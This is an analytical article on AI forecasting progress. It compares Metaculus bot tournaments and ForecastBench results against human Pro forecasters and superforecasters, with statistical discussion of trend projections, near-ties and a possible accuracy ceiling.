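Metaculus calls this a naive extrapolation, and the date is sensitive to the slope. From o3 on its high reasoning setting (14.5 points, April 2025) to Opus 4.5, the best score rose by only about 0.7 points a month. At that rate the lines would cross in November 2027, compared with February 2027 at 1.1 points a month. The choice of models could also bias the line. GPT-5.2 is newer than Opus 4.5 but scored only 13.4 on its high setting, so it does not count as a frontier model. Models with lucky scores are more likely to count, which may make the frontier look a little better than it is.

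Metaculus itself is unsure of the date. Progress could speed up or level off. Scaffolding adds to the gains from better models, so custom bots should improve faster than the trend line. The Pros use language models too, so their accuracy may also rise. The graph would show this slowly, because the Pros' line averages their accuracy over all the questions they have shared with bots since the first model began forecasting. A model could therefore cross the Pros' line while it is still less accurate than the Pros are at that time.

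### Two earlier dates

In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to correct for scaffolding in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He extended Metaculus's trend line to that month and added nine months of progress, Metaculus's estimate of the benefit of good scaffolding. This put the best custom bots at about 31 points, compared with the Pros' 36, and parity about six months away, around January 2027. Several people in the field told him nine months was too low.

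Subtracting nine months from June 2027 instead gives September 2026, so the same graph and adjustment can give dates four months apart. Alexander's figure of 31 implies that plain models were at about 23 points in July 2026, but a line that rises 0.9 points a month and reaches 36 in June 2027 would have been at about 26. He may have read the graph by eye, or the graph may have changed as new scores came in.

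The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had published a separate projection before either of these. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, projected in October 2025 that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

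ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. After an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

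The two benchmarks use rather different questions. All ForecastBench questions are binary, and half are generated automatically from data series, such as whether an expected inflation rate will be higher in a year. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The models in this projection had no access to news, whereas Metaculus's simple bots have it.

GPT-4.5 also came first partly by copying. Its prompts included the current market forecasts, and its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It had not answered any of the same questions as the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare the two indirectly, through models that shared questions with each.

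### Two near-ties

Metaculus next compared bots with Pros in its January to April 2026 tournament. The Pros again answered about a third of the bots' questions, and Metaculus again chose the ten bots by their results on the rest. Wilson (2026) published the outcome on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported an even smaller gap for the summer tournament in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

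| | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team's head-to-head score | −20.03 | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| 95% interval | −28.63 to −11.41 | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |
| Pros who beat every bot | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pros among the top ten individuals | 10 | 9 | 6 |

(The summer interval is a calculation from the published two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2.)

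In spring the Pro team did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, according to Metaculus. The bot team scored −2.5 on binary questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice ones. It led on numeric questions with 3.5 points, up from −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025. There were only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so these figures are rough.

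The overall improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. From the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, the bot team gained 18.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would appear about once in 10,000 such comparisons. This comparison starts from the bots' worst result, but the spring score was also 13.2 points (standard error about 3.1) above the simple average of the first four tournaments, which was −14.5.

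Easier questions may explain part of the improvement. The standard deviation of the head-to-head scores fell from about 42 points per question to about 18, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike, as they would on easier questions. But if easier questions had only shrunk every score in that proportion, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 9, and the spring interval rules out a gap of 9. Most of the improvement must have another cause, and better models and better scaffolding are the obvious candidates.

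Neither tournament shows that the teams are equal. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally accurate, a gap of at least 0.26 points would turn up in 93.5% of samples like this one, not that there is a 93.5% chance they are equal. Metaculus warned against calling the spring result a tie.

Combining the two 2026 tournaments, with more weight on the more precise spring score, gives a score of −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. The Pros could still be four points better, or the bots could be slightly better. A four-point lead is what a perfect forecaster would have over someone who randomly answered 36% or 64% on events with a true probability of 50%. If the Pros' true lead is one point, a tournament would need roughly 2,600 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if its scores varied as little as the spring scores did.

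The two tournaments also can't show whether the bots were still gaining. The change from spring to summer was one point, and Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784.

Nine Pros beat every bot, yet the bot and Pro teams nearly tied that season, partly because the bots gained from being combined. The top bot alone would have scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could read one another's forecasts, so combining theirs probably added less.

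The individual ranking is also less decisive than it looks. Nine Pros averaged between 20.6 and 25.3 points per question in spring, and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, with a 95% interval of 14.4 to 26.5 that includes all nine of those averages. The summer ranking may instead overstate the top bots' skill, because the highest-placed of 274 bots probably had some luck on the shared questions.

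### Why the June 2027 date is still open

The projection is for a single model with one simple prompt. Metaculus combines five runs of that model, each based on little research. The bot team in the near-ties combined the ten best custom bots, many of which used several models and elaborate research. Those bots can match the Pros well before a plain model does, as Metaculus expected when it named scaffolding as a reason to doubt its date. Testing the date would require comparing the best plain model's skill score with the Pros' score.

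Plain models still looked well behind the Pros in the first half of 2026. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together on the 99 spring questions, none of its own simple bots made the top 20, though some of the newest models were missing. In the second quarter of 2025, one of its simple bots had come 11th, directly behind the ten Pros. In May 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 was the leading model, the best plain models were approaching the Community Prediction on Metaculus's graph but were still far below the Pros, as Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten.

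Metaculus has also reported how its best-placed simple bot did against the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to both people and bots.

| Cup | Place among all humans | Place among regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

(Regular forecasters answered more than 75% of the questions.)

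The first column overstates how well the bots did, because many people forecast on only a few questions and so collect few points. Among regular forecasters, the simple bots ranked in the middle or somewhat lower and showed no clear improvement over the three contests.

Custom bots have done much better in the same contest. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. The best human, benshindel, had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

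De Neufville works with Preseen, but he had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he regards the Cup as more like an exhibition match than a strict head-to-head test. With only fifty questions, luck can affect the results a lot. Only two of the ten people who did best in the spring Cup were also in the top ten when Alexander looked at the summer standings in July.

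### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench produced a similar result a few months ahead of its projected date. In July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from markets and forecasting sites, which depend more on judgment than the data questions do.

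This does not quite confirm the projection, because the trend behind the November 2026 date came from models with basic prompts and no news. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. For much the same reason, the near-ties do not settle Metaculus's projection.

The comparison also relied on superforecasters who had last made forecasts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its statistical comparison of them with newer systems becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

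Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised other objections in *Not So Fast*. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can largely be answered from a database. The company also complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or reusing market prices. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but GPT-4.5 had already copied market prices, which are accurate enough for a system that copies them to score well.

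### Is there a ceiling near human accuracy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to stop improving at forecasting once it is about as good as the best people. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that much forecasting error is irreducible because events are partly random, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They add that this applies particularly to teams, especially those with simple automated tools, a description that fits the Pro team well.

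No forecaster can do better than giving each event its true probability, so there must be a limit to how good forecasts can get. People disagree about how close trained forecasters already are to it. De Neufville sees room for AI to improve because bots still cannot read some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Bots can also do in half an hour research that would take him a week, which should help where people fall short for lack of time.

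The 2026 tournaments fit both views, because bots would be roughly even with the Pros for a while whether they were about to level off or pull ahead. The two teams' forecasts have grown more similar, as they would if both were nearing the same limit, but easier questions or shared sources would have a similar effect. The tournaments also cover much more than geopolitics, and a bot could pull ahead on economic data while people still matched it on elections. Preseen's bot has already beaten every human entrant in a Metaculus contest on financial questions.

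Alexander expects a good indication by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. At 0.9 points a month, the best bots would gain about 11 points in a year. A tournament of 100 questions would almost certainly detect a lead of that size if scores varied as much as they did in the spring, but the prediction is about geopolitical questions, and each tournament has far fewer of those.
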